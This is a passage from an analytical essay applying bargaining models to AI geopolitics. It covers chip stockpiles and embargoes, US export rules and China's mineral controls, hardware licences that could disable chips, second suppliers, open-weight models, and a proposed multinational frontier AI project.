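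Banks do cut trade credit to countries that default. Four years after a default, trade credit lines to the median defaulting country were 48 per cent lower than lines to countries that had not defaulted. Kohlscheen and O'Connell also describe Russia's dispute with Germany over $6.4 billion of Soviet-era debt. In early 2001, after its reserves had tripled to $24 billion, Russia delayed its repayments. Germany withheld new export guarantees but settled a year later for $440 million, about 7 per cent of the claim. The debt was in "transfer roubles", an artificial currency for Soviet trade, so part of the discount may reflect doubts about the debt's original value.

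Reserves might also weaken a debtor's bargaining position. Detragiache argued in 1996 that they make repayment less painful, so creditors can extract more. Kohlscheen and O'Connell reply that, if so, a debtor would spend its reserves just before defaulting, but most countries that default still hold some.

### How long a stock of chips lasts

A chip works for years, whereas coal is used up when it burns, so a stock of chips runs short mainly because the work requires more of them every year. The next table shows how many months pass before the stock no longer covers the need, assuming that 10 per cent of the chips fail each year and no new ones arrive.

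| Chips held, as a multiple of today's need | Need grows by 30 per cent a year | Need doubles every year | Need triples every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 | 45 | 21 | 14 |
| 10 | 75 | 35 | 23 |

The slowest growth rate might apply to a bloc that only wants to keep its existing services running. The fastest is closer to that of frontier developers, who have for years increased the computing power behind their largest models several-fold annually. At that rate, a bloc that starts with ten times the compute it needs would use up its surplus in less than two years.

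Chips also lose strategic value as better ones appear. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, in November 2026 President Trump raised the possibility of letting China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips after two or three years, when newer models will have overtaken them. On that view, Blackwell chips will no longer be worth withholding by about 2029.

A stock that will run out helps A much less than one that lasts, because B knows that A's patience is temporary. When bargaining rounds are short, a change T years away has a fraction e^(−½(ρA + ρB)T) of its full effect on today's split. Kohlscheen and O'Connell derive the same rule for a bank that will face a one-off cost on a known date. The next table applies the rule to a stock that keeps A's discount rate at half of B's until it runs out, after which the two rates are equal.

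| How long A's stock lasts | A's share if B's rate is 10 per cent a year | A's share if B's rate is 100 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| No stock | 50 | 50 |
| 1 year | 51.2 | 58.8 |
| 2 years | 52.3 | 62.9 |
| 5 years | 55.2 | 66.3 |
| Indefinitely | 66.7 | 66.7 |

At a rate of 10 per cent, two years of chips bring A only 2.3 units. They bring 12.9 at ten times that rate, which might apply when both blocs expect the gain to disappear unless they agree soon. A stockpile is therefore most useful in urgent talks, but the urgency may come from the same rapid progress that makes the chips obsolete.

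### When the stock becomes an outside option

A stock of chips is an outside option if A could leave the talks and use it to run a separate programme. The option binds only if that programme is worth more than A's default share, and the stock itself raises the default share. Suppose the separate programme is worth 55. If the stock lasts indefinitely and halves A's discount rate, A's default share is 67, so its threat to leave has no effect. If the stock lasts two years at the lower rates in the table, A's default share is only 52.3, so the option binds and A gets 55.

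A's patience may also make B's outside option bind. An option worth 40 doesn't change an even split, because B already gets 50. But if A's patience cuts B's default share to 33, B would rather take the option, so A has to give B 40 and keeps 60 instead of 67.

The value of a separate programme depends on whether A can finish it before the chips run short. With the earlier prize of 90 units and cost of 10, leaving is worth 57.5 if A has enough chips throughout and a 75 per cent chance of success. If the work takes three years but the stock lasts only two, and the shortage cuts A's chance to 40 per cent, leaving is worth 26.

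A debtor country also compares what it would get by ending the talks with what it expects from bargaining. In Kohlscheen and O'Connell's model, either side can end the talks, after which the banks seize what they can and waste part of it. Suppose 100 units are at stake, and ending the talks would leave the country and the banks with 40 each. A country without reserves might expect only 30 from bargaining, so it can credibly threaten to default and get 40. With enough reserves it expects 50, so the threat gains it nothing. Its share can't go above 60, because the banks would then get less than 40 and would prefer to seize what they can.

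### Denying chips to the other side

A bloc that controls chip supply can reduce either what the other bloc would get by leaving the talks or what that bloc earns while they continue. Suppose A and B are dividing 100, and B has an outside option worth 40 and an interim payoff worth 20, while A has neither. B gets 60 and A gets 40. If A cuts B's outside option from 40 to 10, the split doesn't change, because B wasn't going to leave for 40 when it could get 60 by agreeing. If A cuts B's interim payoff from 20 to 0, A's share rises from 40 to 50.

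The two kinds of denial can also work together. If B's outside option were worth 55, B would not take it while it expected 60 from bargaining. If A cut B's interim payoff so that B expected only 50, B would leave unless A gave it 55. A would therefore gain 5 units instead of 10 unless it could also weaken the outside option.

A recent American rule targets computing power that Chinese companies were already using. US law barred China from buying the most advanced chips, but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could rent them in data centres abroad. According to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, they used rented capacity in Southeast Asia to train increasingly capable models.

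On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule requiring suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know gives companies based in China, or in other restricted countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the limit applies to the combined computing power of linked sites, so a customer can't avoid it by renting a little in many places. Suppliers also need licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though companies based in the US are exempt if they report on their chips.

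The rule also applies to some chips already abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a data centre needs permission if it later starts using covered chips to serve restricted customers. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. A bloc can therefore rely on rented chips during the talks only as long as the supplier's government allows it, while chips in its own warehouse keep working after an embargo.

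These restrictions improve Washington's terms only if a deal would end them, because income that Chinese companies lose with or without a deal doesn't affect the split. In his remark about selling Blackwell chips in a few years, Trump tied the sales to the chips' age rather than to any Chinese concession.

### The cost of keeping up an embargo

An embargo also costs the bloc that imposes it, for example in lost sales. Suppose the embargo costs A 1 unit a year, and B will raise A's share from 50 to 55 once its own chips run short. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, A gains by holding out rather than settling for 50 only if B concedes within about 17 months. If the embargo costs A 3 units a year, the limit is about 11 months.

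If B has enough chips for two years, it knows that A would give up an embargo first, so A's threat has no force. With only enough for six months, B does better to concede at once, because A would hold out. A large stockpile can thus defeat an embargo without B ever drawing it down. A would therefore want to announce the embargo before B has built up its stockpile.

Retaliation changes the calculation. Suppose blocs A and B each control something the other needs, start with equal interim payoffs, and discount at 5 per cent. A's restrictions reduce B's interim payoff by 10 units and A's own by 2, and B's restrictions reduce A's by 12 and B's own by 3.

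| Who restricts exports | A's share | A's loss per year of talks | B's loss per year of talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 54 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Only B | 45.5 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Both | 49.5 | 0.7 | 0.65 |

Each bloc gets a larger share if it restricts exports, whatever the other does. But when both restrict exports, the split is almost the same as when neither does, and both lose more in every year of talks. A truce avoids these extra losses and barely changes either side's share. However, a bloc will keep the truce only if it expects the other to retaliate for a violation.

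### Chips against rare earths

The United States and China have been close to this position since late 2024. China accounts for about 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium but only 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Chip makers and defence companies use both metals. An American buyer cut off from Chinese supplies has other sources of antimony but almost none of gallium.

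The following dates come from The Business Times, Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), and The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

| Date | Move |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | China bans exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US and tightens checks on graphite, after Washington widens its chip controls |
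| April 2025 | China restricts exports of seven rare earths, after Trump announces new tariffs |
| October 2025 | China widens the rare-earth controls and adds some industrial diamonds and battery technology |
| November 2025 | After a Trump–Xi summit in South Korea, China suspends the minerals ban and the wider controls for a year, as part of a truce that includes tariff relief |
| 9 November 2026 | China extends the pause on its rare-earth controls to 10 January 2027 |
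| 16 November 2026 | The US releases its rule on renting advanced chips |
| 24 November 2026 | China extends the suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January 2027 |
| 25 November 2026 | The US announces plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods |

The Business Times credits China's export controls on minerals with helping to make Washington back down in 2025. This fits a threat to an interim payoff, because American factories needed the minerals during the talks and China could stop the shipments without ending the talks. The threat did not require the United States to believe that China would abandon trade with it for good.

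Neither side gave up its means of control. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America that exporters in China still need licences and that the ban on sales to US military users remains. Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* reported in November 2026 that rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated. Washington also tightened its chip controls despite the truce.

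China's response to the November rule is harder to interpret. The day after its release, the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the US persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later it extended the suspension of the minerals ban. One reading is that the threat was idle, because bringing back the ban would have ended the tariff truce. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, similarly thought Beijing had to hold off on its rare-earth controls because using them would destroy the truce, and should work on the friendlier members of Trump's team.

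The length of the extension supports another reading. If the suspension lapses in January, the ban returns without any new decision by Beijing, which makes China's threat easier to believe. As Glaser's comments suggest, a two-month extension may also have been the simplest way to align the suspension with the rest of the truce, which is due to expire on 10 January.

China has also retaliated in narrower ways. In August 2026 it tightened export controls on drones and their components, opened a security review of imported printers and copiers, and put six American entities on a countermeasure list, according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026). At the end of November it restricted exports of some advanced robots, as The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reported. Such measures let Beijing respond to American restrictions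 without risking the whole truce.

All of this could have explanations other than bargaining power over supply. Both presidents had domestic reasons to want friendly summits. Trump's party had just lost both chambers of Congress, and James Chen of Tamkang University told CNA that the president "desperately needed a win". Beijing may have held back because it sees Trump as a check on officials who favour harsher measures. George Chen of The Asia Group noted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that agreements on farm goods are easier to reach than agreements on chips, so the two sides may simply have settled what they could. The American rule followed a scandal at Nvidia that drew attention to gaps in the export controls, and may have had little to do with the talks.

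The evidence is strongest that each side can hurt the other during negotiations. It is weaker on how much this changed the terms, because nobody can observe the deal the two governments would have made without the controls. A reimposed minerals ban in January, followed by American concessions on chips, would be better evidence than the 2025 truce, because tariffs and export controls changed together in the truce.

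### Domestic chips as a reply to denial

A bloc cut off from foreign chips can make its own. Huawei and other Chinese companies already design AI chips, and whether China gains from replacing American ones depends on what it can still buy. Suppose B's industry could spend 4 units to produce chips that give B an interim payoff of 12. These chips add nothing while B can rent foreign chips that bring it 20 for the same uses. Once A cuts off the foreign chips, B's own chips raise its share from 50 to 56, a gain of 6 for a cost of 4.

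A therefore gains 10 units at first by denying B chips, since its share rises from 40 to 50, but loses 6 of them once B's industry is ready. A might do better to sell B older chips. Suppose these give B an interim payoff of 10. B's own chips would then add only 2 to its interim payoff and 1 to its share, so B wouldn't build them.

| A's policy | Does B build its own chips? | A's share | B's share after costs |
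|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips freely available | No | 40 | 60 |
| Only older chips available | No | 45 | 55 |
| Full embargo | Yes | 44 | 52 |

Selling older chips leaves both blocs with more than a full embargo would, because B doesn't spend 4 units on replacing chips it can buy. This is one argument for Trump's idea of selling Blackwell chips to China after a few years, and it doesn't depend on goodwill towards China.

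The comparison assumes that B can replace foreign chips quickly. If that takes T years, B's future chips reduce A's share today by only 6e^(−0.05T) units. A full embargo is better for A than selling older chips if B needs more than about 3.6 years to build its own chip industry. The argument for selling older chips is also weaker if B would build that industry anyway for military security, because the sales would give B an interim payoff without preventing the industry from being built.

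Building an entire chip industry takes a long time. Aarne and Petrie wrote in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (April 2025) that no state had a full domestic supply chain for frontier chips. The November 2026 rule also tightened controls on companies that manufacture and package chips for others, which makes it harder for Chinese designers to use factories abroad. But each foreign supplier that a government closes off gives Chinese companies a reason to develop a domestic one. The US government has responded similarly to the minerals ban, urging other large economies to reduce their reliance on China.

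### Licences that let states disable each other's chips

Cutting off the supply of new chips doesn't stop existing ones from running. Aarne and Petrie discuss a proposed secure processor, built into each AI chip, that could prove how the chip is being used and enforce rules on it. The processor could stop the chip from working without a regularly renewed licence that carries a government's cryptographic signature. Two blocs could agree that each must sign the other's licences. Either could then shut down much of the other's computing power by withholding its signature.

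Aarne and Petrie expect this veto to give a lagging state leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology, though they don't expect the blocs to use it regularly. They compare the veto to a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues in which states deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Threatening to withhold a signature would serve the same purpose without bombing.

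The licences make each bloc's interim payoff depend on the other bloc. Suppose A earns an interim payoff of 40 from its AI systems and B earns 10, so A gets 65 of the 100 units and B gets 35. If both withhold their signatures until there is a deal, both interim payoffs fall to zero and each bloc gets 50. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, A loses 2 units a year in such a standoff and B loses 0.5, so B has more reason to start one. Stockpiling licensed chips wouldn't protect A, because the stockpiled chips would stop working too.

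A leader would therefore accept such licences only in return for something else, such as a lower risk of attack by a rival that fears being overwhelmed. Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to prefer a narrower promise, keeping their lead but guaranteeing not to threaten other states' security. A lagging state might refuse, since by the time new threats appeared it would be too far behind to insist on anything. It has reason to demand a veto early, while it still has military and economic leverage.

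The bargaining effect also depends on whose signatures a chip needs. If it needs one from every bloc, each bloc has a veto. If any one bloc's signature is enough, A can sign its own licences, and B can't disable A's chips unless every other signatory agrees. Aarne and Petrie suggest the second design to prevent abuse, but it also removes the lagging state's leverage. They also consider always allowing a basic amount of computation. If that left A with an interim payoff of 15 and B with 5, A would get 55 instead of 50.

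Each bloc would have to trust that the other hadn't hidden a flaw in the processors. One answer is to put two processors in every device, one from each bloc, and have the device lock if their outputs differ. A bloc with a secret stock of ordinary chips, which lack the processor, could also withhold its signature and keep working. If A kept 20 of its 40 units of interim payoff this way while a standoff stopped all of B's chips, A would get 60. Aarne and Petrie therefore want an international body to track chips from the factory and register existing stocks.

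States that can make their own chips could leave the arrangement by producing chips without the processor. Building up a supply would take time, so the other states could react before the leaver had many. Aarne and Petrie suggest spreading out chip production so that no bloc could make chips alone, which would also stop domestic chips from weakening the veto.

Their calculation of whether such agreements would last assumes that winning an uncontrolled race is worth about one and a half times as much as keeping the present balance of power, and that the first state to leave would win with a probability of at most 75 per cent. They find that a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both states in. This depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing the race. Suppose that staying is worth 50, winning 75, losing nothing and a catastrophe −50. With a 75 per cent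 chance of winning, leaving first is worth 56 if there is no risk of catastrophe, so the state leaves. With a 10 per cent risk it is worth 45.6, so the state stays. But if a catastrophe were no worse than losing the race, leaving would be worth 50.6, and the state would leave.

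## Rival alliances and second suppliers

Most countries can't build frontier AI alone or stockpile enough chips to try, so they buy access from companies in the United States or China. If they dislike the terms, they can turn to another supplier, run a weaker model themselves or build a strong one with other countries. Each of these can be an outside option. But rival suppliers and allies bargain too, so what they would give a country isn't fixed, unlike the options of 40 and 60 in the earlier examples.

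### A seller with two buyers

In Abreu and Manea's model, a seller chooses each round whether to bargain with a buyer who values her good at h or a rival who values it at a lower amount, l. A random draw determines whether she or the chosen buyer names a price. If nobody's behaviour depends on earlier rounds, the price approaches max(h/2, l). With h = 100, a rival who values the good at 40 leaves the price at 50, while one who values it at 70 raises the price to 70.

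The rival expects to lose the sale because the seller hardly ever needs to turn to him. He has almost nothing to gain by refusing, so he would pay nearly his full 70 if she came to him. The main buyer has to match that price. The split-the-difference rule would put it at 85.

The price is less certain when the parties react to what happened earlier. Abreu and Manea prove that, if everyone is very patient, any price from h/2 to h, here from 50 to 100, can then arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The range is the same whether the rival's valuation is 40 or 70.

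A price of 50 can arise despite a rival at 70 if everyone expects the seller to return, almost certainly, to whichever buyer she talked to last. A buyer who refuses her offer then has little fear of losing the good. The rival also holds out for a price near 50, so his presence doesn't help her.

The price can exceed 70 if she punishes a refusal by the main buyer with T rounds of pointless talks with the rival. If she refuses an offer herself, she and the main buyer meet again in the next round. Refusing therefore hurts him more than it hurts her, and the price approaches (T + 1)/(T + 2) of his valuation. Two rounds of pointless talks bring her 75, and nine bring her 91. She keeps up the punishment because the main buyer would pay only about 70 if she went back early.

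Abreu and Manea restore the principle by adding two conditions. First, failed talks with one buyer must not dramatically raise the chance that the seller ends up trading with him rather than with the other buyer. This rules out extreme loyalty and keeps the price from falling below 70. Second, the seller must never start talks that she hopes will fail, which rules out pointless talks. If both conditions hold, the price approaches 70, even if the parties still take some account of the past. Neither condition is logically necessary, so whether the principle holds depends on how the parties in a given case behave.

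The price also depends on who can talk to whom. If chance decides which buyer the seller meets, she can't avoid the main buyer for long, and a rival at 40 leaves the price at exactly 50. With a rival at 70, prices up to 100 are still possible, as are some as low as 67, but none below 60. If a buyer who refuses has the right to make the next offer, the seller can't turn to the rival at once, and she gets no more than 50 from the main buyer.

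### A country with two suppliers

A country buying frontier AI is in the position of a seller, because suppliers compete for its contract. Suppose a deal with the main supplier would create a gain of 100 units for the two to split, and a deal with a second supplier would create 70. Under the outside option principle, the country gets 70, compared with 50 if the main supplier were the only one.

The country gets this much only while the main supplier still wants the contract. If the country broke with that supplier for good, it would have only the second one to bargain with, and an even split of the 70 would give it 35. That is less than the 50 it could have had from the main supplier without any rival. It therefore shouldn't announce a switch before it has agreed terms with the new supplier. Exclusive talks with the main supplier would also remove that supplier's reason to offer more. The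 same could happen if a government's staff and software are set up for one supplier, because both suppliers may then expect it to go back there after every failed negotiation.

What counts as a second supplier depends on what the country is bargaining about. Another American company counts when the country negotiates a price with one American company, but not when it negotiates conditions of access with the US government, because both companies have to follow its orders.

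Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) describe in *Sovereign by necessity* how Washington used this power. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told the developer Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. The more widely used model returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards. According to reports that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, other leading American developers have accepted government approval of customers for their most advanced systems, so switching to one of them would give a country little protection.

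Woodward and Rogoyski advise organizations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and to keep a model they can run at home. In practice, choosing different countries means using an American supplier and a Chinese one. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and all fifty top-ranked models come from these two countries. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere are possible alternatives, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) places both below the frontier on estimated training compute.

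### The cost of hedging

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes combining foreign providers in this way as hedging. It uses "middle powers" to mean countries that carry some weight in AI but don't lead its development. Hedging suits countries such as Japan and Singapore, which have the expertise to run a mixed system and face no immediate threat that would push them towards one superpower. A hedging government needs purchasing rules that require different systems to work together. Otherwise it can become tied to one supplier without noticing, as its data formats, software and staff training adapt to that supplier's products. The United States, China and Europe may also distrust a country that buys from all three.

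The costs of switching reduce the value of a second supplier. Suppose that moving to it would cost the country 10 units in new software and training, and that Washington would respond by withdrawing cooperation worth 15. The second supplier, worth 70 before these costs, is then worth only 45. That is less than the 50 the country gets without it, so the country still gets 50. If better purchasing rules cut the cost of moving from 10 to 2, the option would be worth 53 and the country would get 53.

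A supplier's government may also ask the country to give up its second supplier. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China when it secured a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus. The United States may have wanted these limits only for security reasons, but a country that gives up a second supplier worth 70 gets a share of only 50 in every later negotiation, so it should ask for compensation before it signs.

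The Emirates got good terms, but Chatham House attributes them to the country's capital, energy and geopolitical position rather than its ability to buy elsewhere, so the case doesn't show that a second supplier improves a contract. Showing that would require a case in which a buyer got better terms after a rival's offer while everything else it brought to the deal stayed the same.

### Open-weight models

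The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone with enough chips can run it. No government can switch off copies that others have downloaded. Whether such a model is a binding outside option depends on how far it lags behind the best closed models.

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (November 2025), Abecassis, Barry and colleagues put the general lag of open models behind closed ones at more than six months, but wrote that some open models had nearly matched closed ones in certain capabilities after only three months.

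More recent tests measured the gap in performance rather than in months. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing bodies assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. In a test on 41 known software flaws, the most capable closed models ran code of their choice on the target for about 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 did so for none.

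The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less help with such tasks than these results suggest. The gap also matters less for other work. Woodward and Rogoyski think much of cyber defence, such as sorting through logs or deciding which flaws to fix first, doesn't need a frontier model.

A country may therefore have a strong alternative for some uses and a weak one for others. Suppose office work and advanced cyber defence would each create 100 units with the main supplier's model, and an open model would give the country 90 for office work but only 20 for cyber defence. If the country negotiates the two separately, it gets 90 for office work and an equal split of 50 for cyber defence, or 140 in total. If the supplier sells them only as a package, the country gets 110, because the open model would give it that much for both uses and an equal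 split of the 200 would give it only 100. The supplier gains 30 units by bundling, so a country with a good alternative for only some of its needs has reason to negotiate those separately.

In cyber defence too, if the country can run the open model now and still sign with the main supplier next year, the 20 it gets from that model is an interim payoff and raises its share from 50 to 60. But if it would have to rebuild its systems around the open model first, using that model would be closer to leaving the negotiation.

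The supply of open models isn't secure. Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing their next models, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports from July 2026 that Washington was considering restrictions on using Chinese ones. Abecassis and colleagues expect governments to discourage the release of weights once models pose serious security risks. They add that some licences already limit use, and that Meta's Llama licence restricts most military uses. Chatham House warns that relying on open models such as DeepSeek's may be a form of dependence.

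Model copies in a country's own data centre would survive a ban, but they would lose value as frontier models improve. If a stored model is worth 60 units as an outside option today and loses a third of its value each year, it would stop binding after about five months.

### A national fallback

A country also needs chips to run an open model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked accelerators for Kimi K3. The next table gives Woodward and Rogoyski's rough estimates of what a country without frontier capability could afford.

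| What the country pays for | Cost in US dollars |
|---|---|
| Domestic data centres that run open or licensed models for government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions |
| Adapting an open model to the national language or a priority field | Under 10 million per model |
| Testing models and training people to operate them | Tens of millions a year |

Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the hardware and energy cost of a leading model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020, and that a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, compared with about 5 megawatts for Britain's public supercomputer, Isambard-AI.

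Better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. A determined country can therefore build something like last year's model, but not the one its main supplier is selling now.

Such a fallback will seldom be worth more than half of the gain from a frontier contract, so it will seldom bind. It can still raise the country's share without binding if an event that neither side of the negotiation chose could end access, because the fallback is then a breakdown payoff. The Commerce Department's order was such an event for a government negotiating with Anthropic in June 2026. After a contract is signed, the fallback also keeps essential services running through an interruption. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend testing the switch to it regularly, because a fallback that takes months to start up wouldn't have helped in June.

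Many national AI programmes depend on the United States, the country they are meant to protect against. A survey by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, found that about 70 per cent of the sovereign AI projects it tracked had a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners were American.

Days after the June shutdown, Leicht (2026) argued in *The Moonshot* against relying on a model that stays some months behind the frontier. If Washington withholds the best models and they are as important as he fears, a second-best model won't protect anyone. If Washington doesn't withhold them, a country can import them and save the expense of building its own. He adds that followers may fall further behind, since they can't copy models they have no access to and lack the best AI agents for their own research.

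This leaves out the case in which a country can still get access but the terms are negotiable. A weak model can then improve the terms even if the country never relies on it alone. Leicht grants that followers reduce American leverage a little, but how much depends on the importance of the frontier. If everything behind the frontier is worth only 2 units out of 100, even an interim payoff of 2 units raises a country's share by just 1.

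### A shared frontier project

The alternative Leicht considers adequate is a frontier model that several countries build together. Abecassis and colleagues proposed such a partnership in their blueprint seven months earlier. They argue that the cost of running a model grows with its number of users but the cost of training it does not, so ten countries can split the cost of training one model. In their comparison, only the partnership scores well on capability, control and cost. Imported models leave a country exposed to restrictions, open models lag behind, and national champions are expensive and behind the frontier.

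In October 2025 the United States had computing power equivalent to 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, China had 231,000, and the other members of the G7 had 79,000 between them. The leading training run is projected to cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the leading cluster $20.6 billion, which a group of rich countries could afford.

Leicht estimates that the whole project would cost $500 billion over four years. Chips and data centres account for $275 billion to $300 billion of that. Another $80 billion would go to voters, industries and regions that might otherwise turn against the project, and $65 billion would go to staff, whom the project would have to hire away from American laboratories. Most of the rest would buy existing AI companies, rent chips until the new data centres were ready and pay for energy.

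The two estimates differ so much mainly because a projection for one training run leaves out the earlier experiments and the AI agents that help with the research. Leicht thinks these use most of the computing power, and that the famously low training costs of some Chinese models are misleading for the same reason. Abecassis and colleagues hope the partnership won't need to match American spending if it concentrates on promising methods, as DeepSeek and Mistral did. Leicht thinks this is unlikely to work, because a laboratory with more chips would probably find new methods first.

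Both sides rely on judgement. Leicht says his figures may be off by a lot, though he is reasonably confident of their order of magnitude. Planned European capacity does look small beside the 3 million or so chips his project would need. Five "gigafactories" of 100,000 chips each would hold half a million, fewer than Woodward and Rogoyski report for Colossus 2, a single American site.

### Shares and defectors in an alliance

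Even a successful project is worth less as an outside option than its total output suggests, because each member can count only on its own share. Suppose three countries each expect 50 units from the main supplier. Together they could build a model worth 80 to each of them, at a total cost of 60. The project would be worth 180 after costs, or 60 to each country if they split it evenly. That 60 is each country's outside option, so the supplier has to give each of them 60 to keep its business.

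The split may not be even. When all three members must consent, the bargaining model allows almost any division, and the member that hosts the laboratory or supplies the key researchers may insist on more. If that member gets 80, the other two get 50 each, which is no more than the supplier would give them anyway. The project then improves the terms of only one member, although its total value is unchanged.

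Members can also leave, and each departure makes the project more expensive for the others.

| Countries in the project | Cost for each | Value to each after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 30 | 50 |
| 1 | 60 | 20 |

If the supplier wins over one country with an offer slightly above 60, the other two are left with options worth 50, which no longer bind. The supplier then gives the three countries about 160 in total instead of 180. Even the first country may accept less than 60. If each member fears that another is about to leave, it values its own place in the project at 50 and will accept anything slightly higher.

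Leicht considers defection the project's main danger. He expects Washington to offer individual members data centre investment and exemptions from export controls, and he doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. He would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. The countries he leaves out have much that the project needs, such as British researchers and the Japanese and Korean semiconductor industries.

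His remedy is to have members commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in a way that they can't take back if they leave. Suppose each country in the example pays its 20 at the start and loses it by leaving. If one leaves, the other two still have a fully funded project worth 80 to each of them. The supplier now has to offer 80 to win a country over, which leaves that country with 60 after its payment. Each member gets the same 60 as before but no longer has to trust the others to stay. However, the three countries have spent 60 units on a model they may never use. The remedy also works less well for staff, since governments can't stop researchers from accepting a better offer.

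Delay also reduces the option's value. Leicht thinks the project might deploy a frontier model within two years of launch if things go well. A payoff of 60 that arrives in two years is worth about 49 today to a country that discounts at 10 per cent a year, so the option would no longer bind.

The project also needs American chips, which Washington could refuse to sell. Leicht suggests that members threaten to withhold European chipmaking machines and other supplies if it does. He calls the threat highly risky, and expects it to work mainly because American officials would rather tolerate a project they expect to fail than endanger their own supply chain. But officials who expect the project to fail have no reason to offer its members better terms, and once they take it seriously enough to make concessions, they also have a reason to stop the chips.

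Allies have built a second supplier before. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that Europe paid for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because the United States could deny others GPS in a crisis. Russia and China also developed systems, and the three together cost tens of billions of dollars. Leicht estimates that an AI project would cost far more, and it would also have to catch up with a rival that improves every few months.

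Leicht doesn't expect governments to find $500 billion, and concludes that for now they should manage their dependence through access deals and investment. A reply on Substack by guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, praises the essay but warns that it could become a case for doing nothing.

Leicht doesn't expect middle powers to get far by regulating American developers either. Schwab and colleagues summarize his view that enforcement of the EU's AI Act against these companies is politically fragile and that international rules can't bind Washington. The threshold rule supports this view, since a country that would be worse off without American models can't credibly threaten to shut them out for good. It could still delay approval while it negotiates, because that would cost the developer revenue without ending the talks. Few countries have the legal means to do so. In the 20 jurisdictions that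 Schwab and colleagues mapped, only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and none outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

Countries can share the work of running a model more easily than the work of training one. Taylor and Tan (2025) describe how AI laboratories and cloud providers pooled computing power to offer Apertus, an open model built in Switzerland. Data centres in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia can all serve its users. If one country drops out, the others lose some capacity but their cost per user barely changes, so a supplier gains little by persuading one to leave. The arrangement gives its members a modest fallback, though it doesn't produce a frontier model.
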